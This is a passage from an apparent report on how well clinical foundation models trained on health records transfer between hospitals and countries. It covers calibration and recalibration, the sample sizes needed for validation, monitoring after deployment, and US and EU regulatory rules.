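### Models tested on records from elsewhere

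Few of the available studies test zero-shot transfer. The clearest example is *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which trained the model Delphi-2M on UK Biobank and tested it on Danish registries. The table compares this study's design with those of the other studies.

| Study | Moved from and to | Local records used for pretraining | Task labels used | Zero-shot transfer? |
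|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues, Delphi-2M | UK Biobank to Denmark | None | None | Yes |
| *FlatASCEND* | MIMIC-IV to eICU | None at first, then brief adaptation | None | Yes before adaptation, but only for the quality of generated records |
| Burkhart and colleagues | MIMIC-IV to Chicago | None | Boston labels, later Chicago labels too | No |
| The multi-center study | Stanford to SickKids and MIMIC-IV | None, or continued pretraining | Local labels | No |
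| Hegselmann and colleagues, CLMBR-T-base | Stanford to UK Biobank | None | Local labels | No |

Delphi-2M, a model with 2.2 million parameters, predicts the rates of death and more than 1,000 diagnoses from a person's earlier diagnoses, age, sex and a few facts about lifestyle. Shmatko and colleagues trained it on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants and applied it, with unchanged weights, to 1.93 million Danes. The mean AUROC across diseases was 0.67 in Denmark, compared with 0.69 on later data from UK Biobank. Diseases that were easy to predict in one country were mostly easy to predict in the other, with a correlation of 0.76.

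The Danish test of Delphi-2M is good evidence that patterns of disease carry over between countries, but it avoided many of the problems that a hospital would face. Delphi-2M uses broad diagnosis codes, such as E11 without the digits that follow, and only the first occurrence of each. The researchers converted older Danish codes, removed codes that UK Biobank did not contain, and chose people similar in age to the UK Biobank participants. The model ran without lifestyle data, which were not available in Denmark. A model that depends on detailed drug codes and laboratory values would be much harder to move to a new hospital.

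The absolute risks that Delphi-2M predicts are less certain than its ranking of people by risk. Its predicted rates closely matched the observed ones within UK Biobank, but the main Danish comparison used AUROC, which measures only ranking. Shmatko and colleagues also found that the model had learned peculiarities of how UK Biobank collected its data. Most volunteers joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and the data contain no deaths before recruitment. Some participants' hospital records were missing, which affected the model's predictions. It predicted septicaemia, a dangerous infection that hospitals usually diagnose, at eight times the rate in people who had any other hospital data. The Danish diagnoses come from a hospital register, so the same effect could raise predicted rates there for no medical reason.

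*FlatASCEND* shows that transfer can go badly even when almost every code has a match. Its 14.5-million-parameter model was trained on MIMIC-IV and tested on eICU, a database of intensive care stays at 208 American hospitals. Only 0.7% of eICU tokens were outside the model's vocabulary, but the mix of tokens was different. Diagnoses rose from 1.5% of tokens in MIMIC-IV to 18.1% in eICU, while medications fell from 12.7% to 4.8%.

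On records from the new hospitals, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose from 6.3 to 776. Assigning equal probability to all 220 tokens in the vocabulary would have scored 220, so the model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens. After 5,000 more training steps on eICU records, which took about half an hour on one graphics processor, perplexity fell to 27.4. The overlap in event types between generated and real records (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.954 to 0.682 at the new hospitals, then rose to 0.820 after the extra training.

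The overlap index is weak evidence, because the paper also shows that simple samplers that ignore the patient's history can match the model on such measures. The fall in perplexity is more convincing. Neither figure measures how well the model predicts an outcome, but simulated futures are unlikely to give reliable risk estimates if the model predicts the next event badly. The adaptation used local records without task labels, so a forecast from the adapted model would still be zero-shot for the task, but not for the hospital.

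### Labels from the old hospital

Burkhart and colleagues transferred classifiers trained on Boston data to Chicago, which is a different problem from transferring a model's own forecasts. They first fitted linear probes to Boston labels, then fine-tuned the whole network on the same labels, then continued fine-tuning on about 7,000 Chicago stays. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Outcome | Boston, probe | Chicago, same probe | Chicago, fine-tuned on Boston labels | Chicago, fine-tuned on Boston and Chicago labels |
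|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Intensive care after the first day | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Mechanical ventilation after the first day | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

The prediction of death transferred to Chicago, but the probe for intensive care was barely better than chance there. A difference in outcome frequency cannot be the cause, because among patients not in intensive care during the first day, about 4.6% went there later in Boston and 4.8% in Chicago. The prevalence correction would therefore have changed almost nothing. Burkhart and colleagues point to differences in patients, triage policy, staffing and equipment, and documentation. The Chicago data also come from March 2020 to March 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic, while the Boston data end in 2019, so the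 change of hospital is confounded with the change of period.

The probe and the fine-tuned model both had an AUROC of 0.795 for intensive care in Boston, but the fine-tuned model was clearly better in Chicago, so a test in Boston would not have shown which classifier was safer to use in Chicago. The outlier detector did not help much either. It flagged 48% of the Chicago test patients as unusual compared with Boston's, but the fine-tuned model ranked patients slightly more accurately among those flagged than among the others.

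Training on Chicago labels reversed most of the deterioration in the intensive care and ventilation predictions but made the other two slightly worse. The Chicago training patients were first admitted in the five weeks from 1 March 2020, when hospitals were unusually disrupted, and may not have been representative of patients in the following two years.

### Local labels and local pretraining

The multi-center study reported much better results, but it fitted a new classifier at each hospital. So, like the Columbia test of a Stanford model, it measured whether the vectors remained useful. The table gives mean AUROCs over eight tasks, with the ECE in brackets.

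| Predictor, trained on local labels | SickKids | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting machine | 0.855 (0.015) | 0.807 (0.016) |
| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.880 (0.005) | 0.828 (0.007) |
| Stanford model, continued pretraining on local records | 0.901 (0.006) | 0.848 (0.005) |

The model's lead in AUROC over the boosted trees was statistically significant only after continued pretraining. But for predicting stays of a week or more, the boosted trees had the highest AUROC at both hospitals, ahead even of foundation models pretrained there. Length of stay depends on local discharge practice as well as illness, and it is also one of the outcomes for which predictions transferred poorly from Boston to Chicago.

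Continued pretraining needed far fewer patients than pretraining from scratch. With 10% of the SickKids pretraining data, or 40% of the MIMIC-IV data, the adapted Stanford model's performance did not differ significantly from that of a local model pretrained on the full dataset. The Stanford model also transferred to SickKids better than a model pretrained on MIMIC-IV, perhaps because Stanford's dataset was larger and included a children's hospital.

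As in the Columbia benchmark, the low calibration errors were measured on the locally trained classifiers, not on the model's own forecasts. Researchers still use the Stanford model this way. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* (Nicora, Negri and colleagues, October 2026) used the model's vectors to predict length of stay for 99,884 admissions at an Italian hospital.

Continued pretraining uses no task labels, so it could also improve zero-shot forecasts at a new hospital. None of the studies in the table above scored such forecasts of an outcome before and after the extra training.

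### When the ranking is good and the risks are wrong

Lee and colleagues tested the language model MedJev in October 2026 on five yes-or-no tasks from hospital records. The results, given in the table, show that the quality of a model's ranking and calibration can differ widely. Recalibration left the AUROC unchanged.

| Outcome | Frequency | AUROC | ECE, zero-shot | ECE, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
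| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.926 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.671 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Stay of more than seven days | 22.9% | 0.688 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Admission, predicted at triage | 37.9% | 0.745 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 44.9% | 0.742 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

MedJev ranked patients best but had the worst calibration. Its average predicted risk of death was 31%, so for every 1,000 patients it predicted about 312 deaths when 26 occurred. A doctor who took its predictions as patients' actual chances of dying would greatly overestimate their risk. Its AUROC was still 0.926 because raising everyone's predicted risk can leave the ranking unchanged, as with the doubled readmission risks in the first section.

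These figures do not measure transfer to a new hospital, because Lee and colleagues adapted MedJev on clinical notes from MIMIC-IV, which also supplied the test patients. Qwen3.5-9B, the model MedJev was built from, was not adapted on those notes. It had an AUROC of 0.899 for death and an even larger calibration error, 0.43. A language model's answers are not based on any particular hospital's death rate, so there is no old rate to use in the prevalence correction.

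Lee and colleagues used Platt scaling instead, the method that also corrected RAVEN's scores. It adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

The numbers a and b are estimated from labelled data on local patients. The prevalence correction is the special case in which a is 1 and b is the logarithm of the odds ratio, which was −1.69 in the earlier example. Changing b raises or lowers every predicted risk, while a value of a below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, for instance, predictions of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%.

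Recalibration takes few labels compared with training a classifier. Lee and colleagues report that 50 labelled patients reduced the ECE for death from 0.286 to about 0.03. Predicting zero risk for everyone would give an ECE of 0.026, so the lower ECE does not show that the predicted risks were useful. If they drew the 50 patients at random, they would have had only one or two deaths to learn from. With 200 examples, the ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the tasks.

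On some tasks, a hospital with 200 labels could also train a conventional model that ranks patients as well as MedJev. For predicting admission, boosted trees needed about 200 labels to match it at triage and about 100 two hours after arrival. For predicting death, no conventional model matched it with up to 1,000 labels, although MIMIC-IV had more than 265,000 available for training.

### What recalibration leaves unrepaired

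Platt scaling keeps patients in the same order as long as the slope a is positive, so it can't improve a poor ranking. The Boston probe for intensive care had an AUROC of 0.529 in Chicago. Recalibrating it would give nearly every patient a risk close to the average of 5%, so the predictions would be well calibrated but almost useless for deciding which patients to watch.

Recalibration also can't restore information that the model never received. Suppose 200 patients all have a predicted risk of 20%. For 100 of them, the model received the drug codes, and their true risk is 10%. For the other 100, the software dropped the codes, and their true risk is 30%. The average true risk is 20%, so the ECE is zero and doesn't reveal the errors. Any correction that uses only the predicted risk will treat both groups alike. Separate corrections would help, but only if the hospital knew which patients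 had lost codes and had enough labels for both groups.

Recalibration can only partly correct for a difference in how two hospitals define an outcome. In the earlier Columbia diabetes example, it could lower the average predicted risk from 30% to 20%, but it could not identify the patients who would receive a code without meeting the full definition.

A calibration correction may not transfer to new data or last over time. When Lee and colleagues fitted a correction on medical exam questions and applied it to a set of diagnostic cases, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.071 to 0.112. A correction fitted in one year can also become wrong when the hospital's patients, policies or coding change.

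For rare outcomes, even the average risk is hard to estimate. If 4 of 200 local patients have the outcome, the observed frequency is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%. Predicted risks rescaled to average 2% could be more than twice as high as they should be, or less than half.

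## What hospitals and regulators can conclude before deployment

A hospital needs evidence about the predictor it will run. A benchmark score may come from a different predictor, even when both use the same pretrained model, so the relevant test depends on how the hospital plans to generate its predictions.

### Three ways to deploy a model

Suppose three hospitals adopt the same pretrained model. The first fine-tunes it to predict readmission. The second leaves the weights unchanged and fits a probe to its own labelled discharges. The third lets staff ask about any outcome, and answers by using the model to simulate a patient's possible futures and counting how many include that outcome.

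| Deployment | Test that supports it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier fine-tuned for one outcome | Ranking and calibration of the fine-tuned classifier on later patients at the same hospital | Other outcomes, other hospitals, and the effect of changes in care |
| Shared model with a locally fitted probe | The same test of the probe, on patients who played no part in fitting it | Other outcomes, and any later version of the shared model |
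| Model that staff may ask about any outcome | A zero-shot test at the hospital for each question, with the same number of futures and the same counting rules as in use | Every question that nobody has tested |

Label-trained benchmarks are useful to the first two hospitals, which use a trained classifier instead of the model's own forecasts and so need not worry about a poor zero-shot score. Only the third hospital depends on those forecasts, and a probe's AUROC is a poor guide to their quality.

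A hospital can also limit zero-shot forecasts to a short, fixed list of outcomes, so that it can test the model on each one.

A hospital can't check every question in advance if the set of questions is open-ended. Combining 500 outcomes, four time windows and ten patient groups already gives 20,000 questions. A program can score many of those with coded outcomes on the same past patients, so the labels may take little work. But if a clinician spent ten minutes checking each definition and result, the work would take more than 3,300 hours, and staff could still ask questions that no one had checked.

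Testing a random sample of questions is more practical. If the model passes on all 59 randomly chosen questions, the hospital can be 95% confident that it would pass on at least 95% of the questions in that pool, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. This is evidence that the model is generally reliable on the pool, but it does not show that its answer to a particular question is sound. Staff also do not choose their questions at random, and they may use the model most often for unusual cases.

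Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), by Bedi, Fries and Shah, argues that these models are simulators rather than predictors, so an outcome may occur more or less often in the simulated futures than among real patients. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test calibration before using a predicted risk. But once a hospital has done so for a particular question, it can treat the prediction like any other risk estimate.

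### How many patients a validation needs

The third hospital still needs labels to check its forecasts, so zero-shot prediction moves the need for labels from training to validation.

Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of true cases that the model flags. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s)/d²

patients with the outcome. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 246. If 1% of patients have the outcome, the hospital has to follow some 24,600 patients to find that many.

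| Frequency of the outcome | Patients needed | Time at 20,000 discharges a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2,050 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 1% | 24,600 | 15 months |
| 0.1% | 246,000 | 12 years |

Past records can shorten the wait if they are recent and contain only what staff knew at the time of each prediction. They help less when the outcome has no code, because someone must then read the charts to identify it. At ten minutes a chart, reading 24,600 charts would take 4,100 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

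Zero-shot prediction of a single outcome still removes the need for training labels, but validating predictions for hundreds of outcomes could easily cost more than training one classifier would have. In 2023, Wornow and colleagues found little evidence that foundation models make deployment simpler and cheaper. Any such claim has to account for the cost of validation.

### When a developer's figures do not hold

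The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a model doing worse at a hospital than its developer had reported. It was a conventional model for one outcome, not a foundation model, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

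Part of the gap probably came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic also objected that the study left out the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. In 2022 the company revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data first. This fix requires labeled data from each hospital, which zero-shot prediction is meant to make unnecessary.

Even a model with a good AUROC at the hospital can miss most of the patients it is meant to find. *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* tested another of the company's single-outcome models on 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems. In the results, published in 2026, the model ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.815. But it classified only 185 of the 2,362 patients who went on to have an opioid use disorder or overdose as high risk, a sensitivity of 7.8%. About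 one in 14 of the patients it flagged had the outcome. A lower threshold would have found more cases but raised more false alarms, and the AUROC does not show which threshold to use.

### From silent running to routine use

Before staff see any predictions, a hospital can run the model silently on live data, store its predictions, and compare them with what happens later. This can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as laboratory results that arrive too late or pharmacy codes that the software drops. For a common outcome such as readmission, six weeks of discharges and another 30 days of follow-up may be enough.

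The stored predictions can also help set the threshold. If a nurse phones every patient with a risk of at least 25%, the hospital is in effect accepting three unnecessary calls for each patient who would have been readmitted, since 0.75/0.25 is 3. The hospital should choose the threshold on one group of patients and check it on another.

The number of simulated futures also affects which patients get a call. Suppose the model's own probability of readmission for a patient is 30%. With 20 simulated futures, the estimate will fall below the 25% threshold 24% of the time, and the patient will get no call. With 100 futures, this happens about 11% of the time. A validation that used 100 futures therefore doesn't apply to a system that generates 20 to save computing time.

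Subgroup checks need many more patients. If a group includes only 25 patients with the outcome, the margin of error around a sensitivity of 80% is about 16 percentage points, so a hospital can detect large failures in small groups but not modest ones. Bedi, Fries and Shah also recommend checking whether forecasts depend on administrative shortcuts, such as discharge codes, rather than on the patient's condition.

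Good predictions may still not help patients. One study measured deaths after hospitals connected alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index, a single-outcome model, directly to rapid response teams. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reported that mortality fell by 18%. Xi (2026) summarizes this as an association in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, so other changes in care may explain some of the fall. The study also covered only one model, one kind of alert and one response, while a tool that answers any question has no single response to test.

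Monitoring becomes harder once staff act on the predictions. Suppose 100 flagged patients each have a 40% risk of readmission without intervention, and phone calls prevent ten of the 40 expected readmissions. The hospital observes 30 and may conclude that the model overestimates risk. If it then lowers the predictions, some patients will drop below the threshold and lose the calls. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received a call and, where ethical, keep a comparison group.

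Hospitals also need to test the model again after every update. An update to a shared model changes its vectors, so a probe fitted to the old vectors may no longer work. For the third hospital, an update changes the answers to all questions at once. A hospital can compare the old and new versions within days by running both on a fixed set of past patients, although it should replace that set regularly as care changes.

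An open-ended tool also needs a rule for refusing questions. The hospital could keep a register of validated questions, each with its outcome definition, time window, patient group, model version and number of simulated futures. The software would give a patient's risk only for questions on the register. It would also decline to answer if it had dropped too many of the patient's codes or if too many of the simulated futures were unfinished. The hospital could send questions that aren't on the register to a research team for testing.

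A doctor who gets no answer from the model will guess, and the model's untested estimate might well be better than that guess. However, the doctor cannot tell when it is, and may give a percentage too much weight because it looks precise.

### How hospitals use Epic's model now

Epic's model is the most important test of these ideas because of the company's reach. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that Epic has 43.7% of the American market for acute-care record systems. Epic now calls the whole family of models Curiosity, including those this report has so far called Comet.

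As of August 2026, 20 healthcare organisations were working to validate Curiosity. Epic planned to build it into its record software in March 2027 and to offer it to every organisation that contributes to Cosmos, the database it was trained on. According to Epic's *Comet: a new medical intelligence for clinical and operational insights*, researchers at those organisations could explore new uses for it in a virtual lab from February 2026. This falls short of use in routine care, and Guo and colleagues' 2026 review found no reported deployments of EHR foundation models.

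Epic plans to use Curiosity both for a fixed list of uses and for open-ended questions. The company says it will evaluate Curiosity case by case before building it into specific workflows, which is the right approach for a fixed list. But its chief executive, Judy Faulkner, also told customers that Curiosity can present possible answers "even when there's no published study to review". Curiosity's answers to such questions may not have been validated beforehand either.

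The published validation mostly uses patients from Cosmos itself. Epic's *About Cosmos* refers readers to the methods paper by Waxler and colleagues, in which the models generally matched or beat task-specific ones. Nagarathnam and colleagues' paper on the August 2026 version adds more tests.

A more focused Yale study published in 2026, *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model*, followed 3,000 adults who went home from emergency departments in 2022 after treatment for abdominal pain. In predicting which patients would return within 30 days and be admitted, Curiosity had an AUROC of 0.83 and an AUPRC of 0.37, compared with 0.70 and 0.13 for boosted trees trained on that outcome. Across 45 steps in patients' later care, such as from a return visit to an admission, the median calibration error was 1.3 percentage points.

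This is direct evidence about zero-shot forecasts, and none of the 3,000 patients had been in the training set. But they came from the same hospital network as the training data, and only 4.1% of them, about 123 people, had the main outcome. With so few cases, the margin of error around a sensitivity of 80% would be about 7 percentage points for the whole network, and no single hospital could conclude much from its own patients. Results from the 20 organisations would be more useful to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the model, especially if reported separately for each site.

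### Rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four criteria that software must meet to fall outside the legal definition of a device:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
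2. It works from medical information of the kind that clinicians normally discuss.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

How FDA treats a prediction can depend on its time window. Although software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from a few standard measurements gives a single answer, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if the software meets the other criteria. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a device under FDA oversight, as does software that detects sepsis and alerts staff. An open-ended model could be asked for both kinds of prediction. The boundary between them is also unclear because FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways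 from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the studies that validated "the algorithm/recommendations", the data behind them and any inputs missing for the patient. The sensible reading is that developers of a zero-shot tool should report zero-shot results, but the guidance does not state this explicitly, and its recommendations are not binding.

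Simulation may also make the fourth criterion hard to meet. In one of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram remains a device partly because doctors cannot see which variables most influenced its suggestions. A simulated result such as "readmission in 18 of 100 futures" doesn't show doctors which variables most influenced it either.

When software counts as a medical device, developers generally have to provide evidence for its intended use, which is closer to testing the deployed predictor. It is less clear what evidence would support an intended use as broad as "any outcome". In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on evaluating devices that use generative AI before sale and monitoring them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposed framework based on how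 independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. Those two factors could determine how much evidence a developer needs, but not whether testing a model trained on labels can substitute for testing it zero-shot.

The discussion paper imposes no duties. It drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

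Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, has proposed that Congress create a framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks such models should be neither treated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. The first two hospitals in the table could fall under such a framework if they were academic centres.

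A second set of American rules covers record software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products. Under the HTI-1 rule, a developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of certified software must give users access to 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its intended use, the uses to avoid, its performance and its validation on outside data.

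These disclosures concern the tool the developer supplies, so they should describe the predictions users see. But HTI-1 is a transparency rule and does not require developers to run new tests. For several items, including external validation and performance on local data, a developer may state that no information is available. A hospital could learn from such a statement that nobody has tested a zero-shot forecast elsewhere.

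On 29 December 2025, the US health department published proposals that would remove many certification criteria and drop these detailed disclosures for predictive tools. National Law Review's *The HTI-5 Proposed Rules* (2026) describes the proposals as an effort to reduce burdens on developers. A hospital that wants the disclosures should therefore require them in its contract with the developer.

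### Rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Most such software is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The manufacturer must state an intended purpose and provide a clinical evaluation that supports it. For a readmission classifier, the evidence must be about the classifier being sold, but it need not come from the hospital that buys it. The regulation does not mention zero-shot prediction. An intended purpose of answering any question would be hard to support, because the clinical evaluation would have to cover every medical use the manufacturer claims.

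Hospitals that build a device for their own patients are exempt from much of the regulation if they meet certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets their needs. A hospital that fits its own probe may qualify, but it would still have to meet the general safety and performance requirements.

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. Developers must test a system against metrics they chose in advance to suit its intended purpose, and must state its accuracy in the instructions. Training and test data must reflect the setting where people will use the system, as far as its intended purpose requires. Hospitals must monitor the system in use and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

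Together these duties come closer than the American certification rules to requiring evidence on how a model will be used once deployed, because they tie testing to the purpose and the setting. They would not automatically require a new validation at each hospital. They do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 has them start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed changing how the Act covers medical devices.

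### Reporting a validation with TRIPOD+AI

A hospital can ask developers to report their studies in a standard form, whatever the law requires. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. It covers the outcome and its time window, the choice of patients, the sample size, missing data, calibration and performance in subgroups. A hospital can use the same checklist for its own validation.

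The checklist applies to any prediction model, so zero-shot studies should add details of their simulated patient futures. It guides reporting but doesn't set a standard of quality, so a study can follow every item and still show that a model performs badly, or test a probe when the hospital intends to use simulation.

### Whether local validation is enough

Some researchers argue that a model's scores elsewhere hardly matter if a hospital uses its own patients' data to test the exact predictor it will deploy. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) take a similar position in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. The argument is convincing for one fixed outcome. A hospital that has followed 246 patients with the outcome, checked calibration and run the model silently knows more about how well the predictor works on its patients than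 any benchmark could show.

The argument is weaker for the third hospital, which can only test the questions it has thought of. It could use benchmarks that include zero-shot tests to learn which kinds of question models tend to get wrong, such as those with long time windows, and so which to test first or refuse.

Many hospitals lack the means to validate models on their own data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have made these checks. If regulators rely on local validation alone, patients at poorer hospitals will get the least tested predictions.

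Ten small hospitals could pool 25 patients each with the outcome, which would give them enough for the 5-point margin. The model could still fail at one hospital without changing the pooled figure much, so each hospital could use its own 25 cases to look for a large failure. Suppose the pooled sensitivity is 80% and a hospital investigates if the model finds 15 or fewer of its 25 cases. If the model works as well there as elsewhere, the chance of a false alarm is under 2%. If the sensitivity at that hospital is really 50%, the check will catch the problem 89% of the time.
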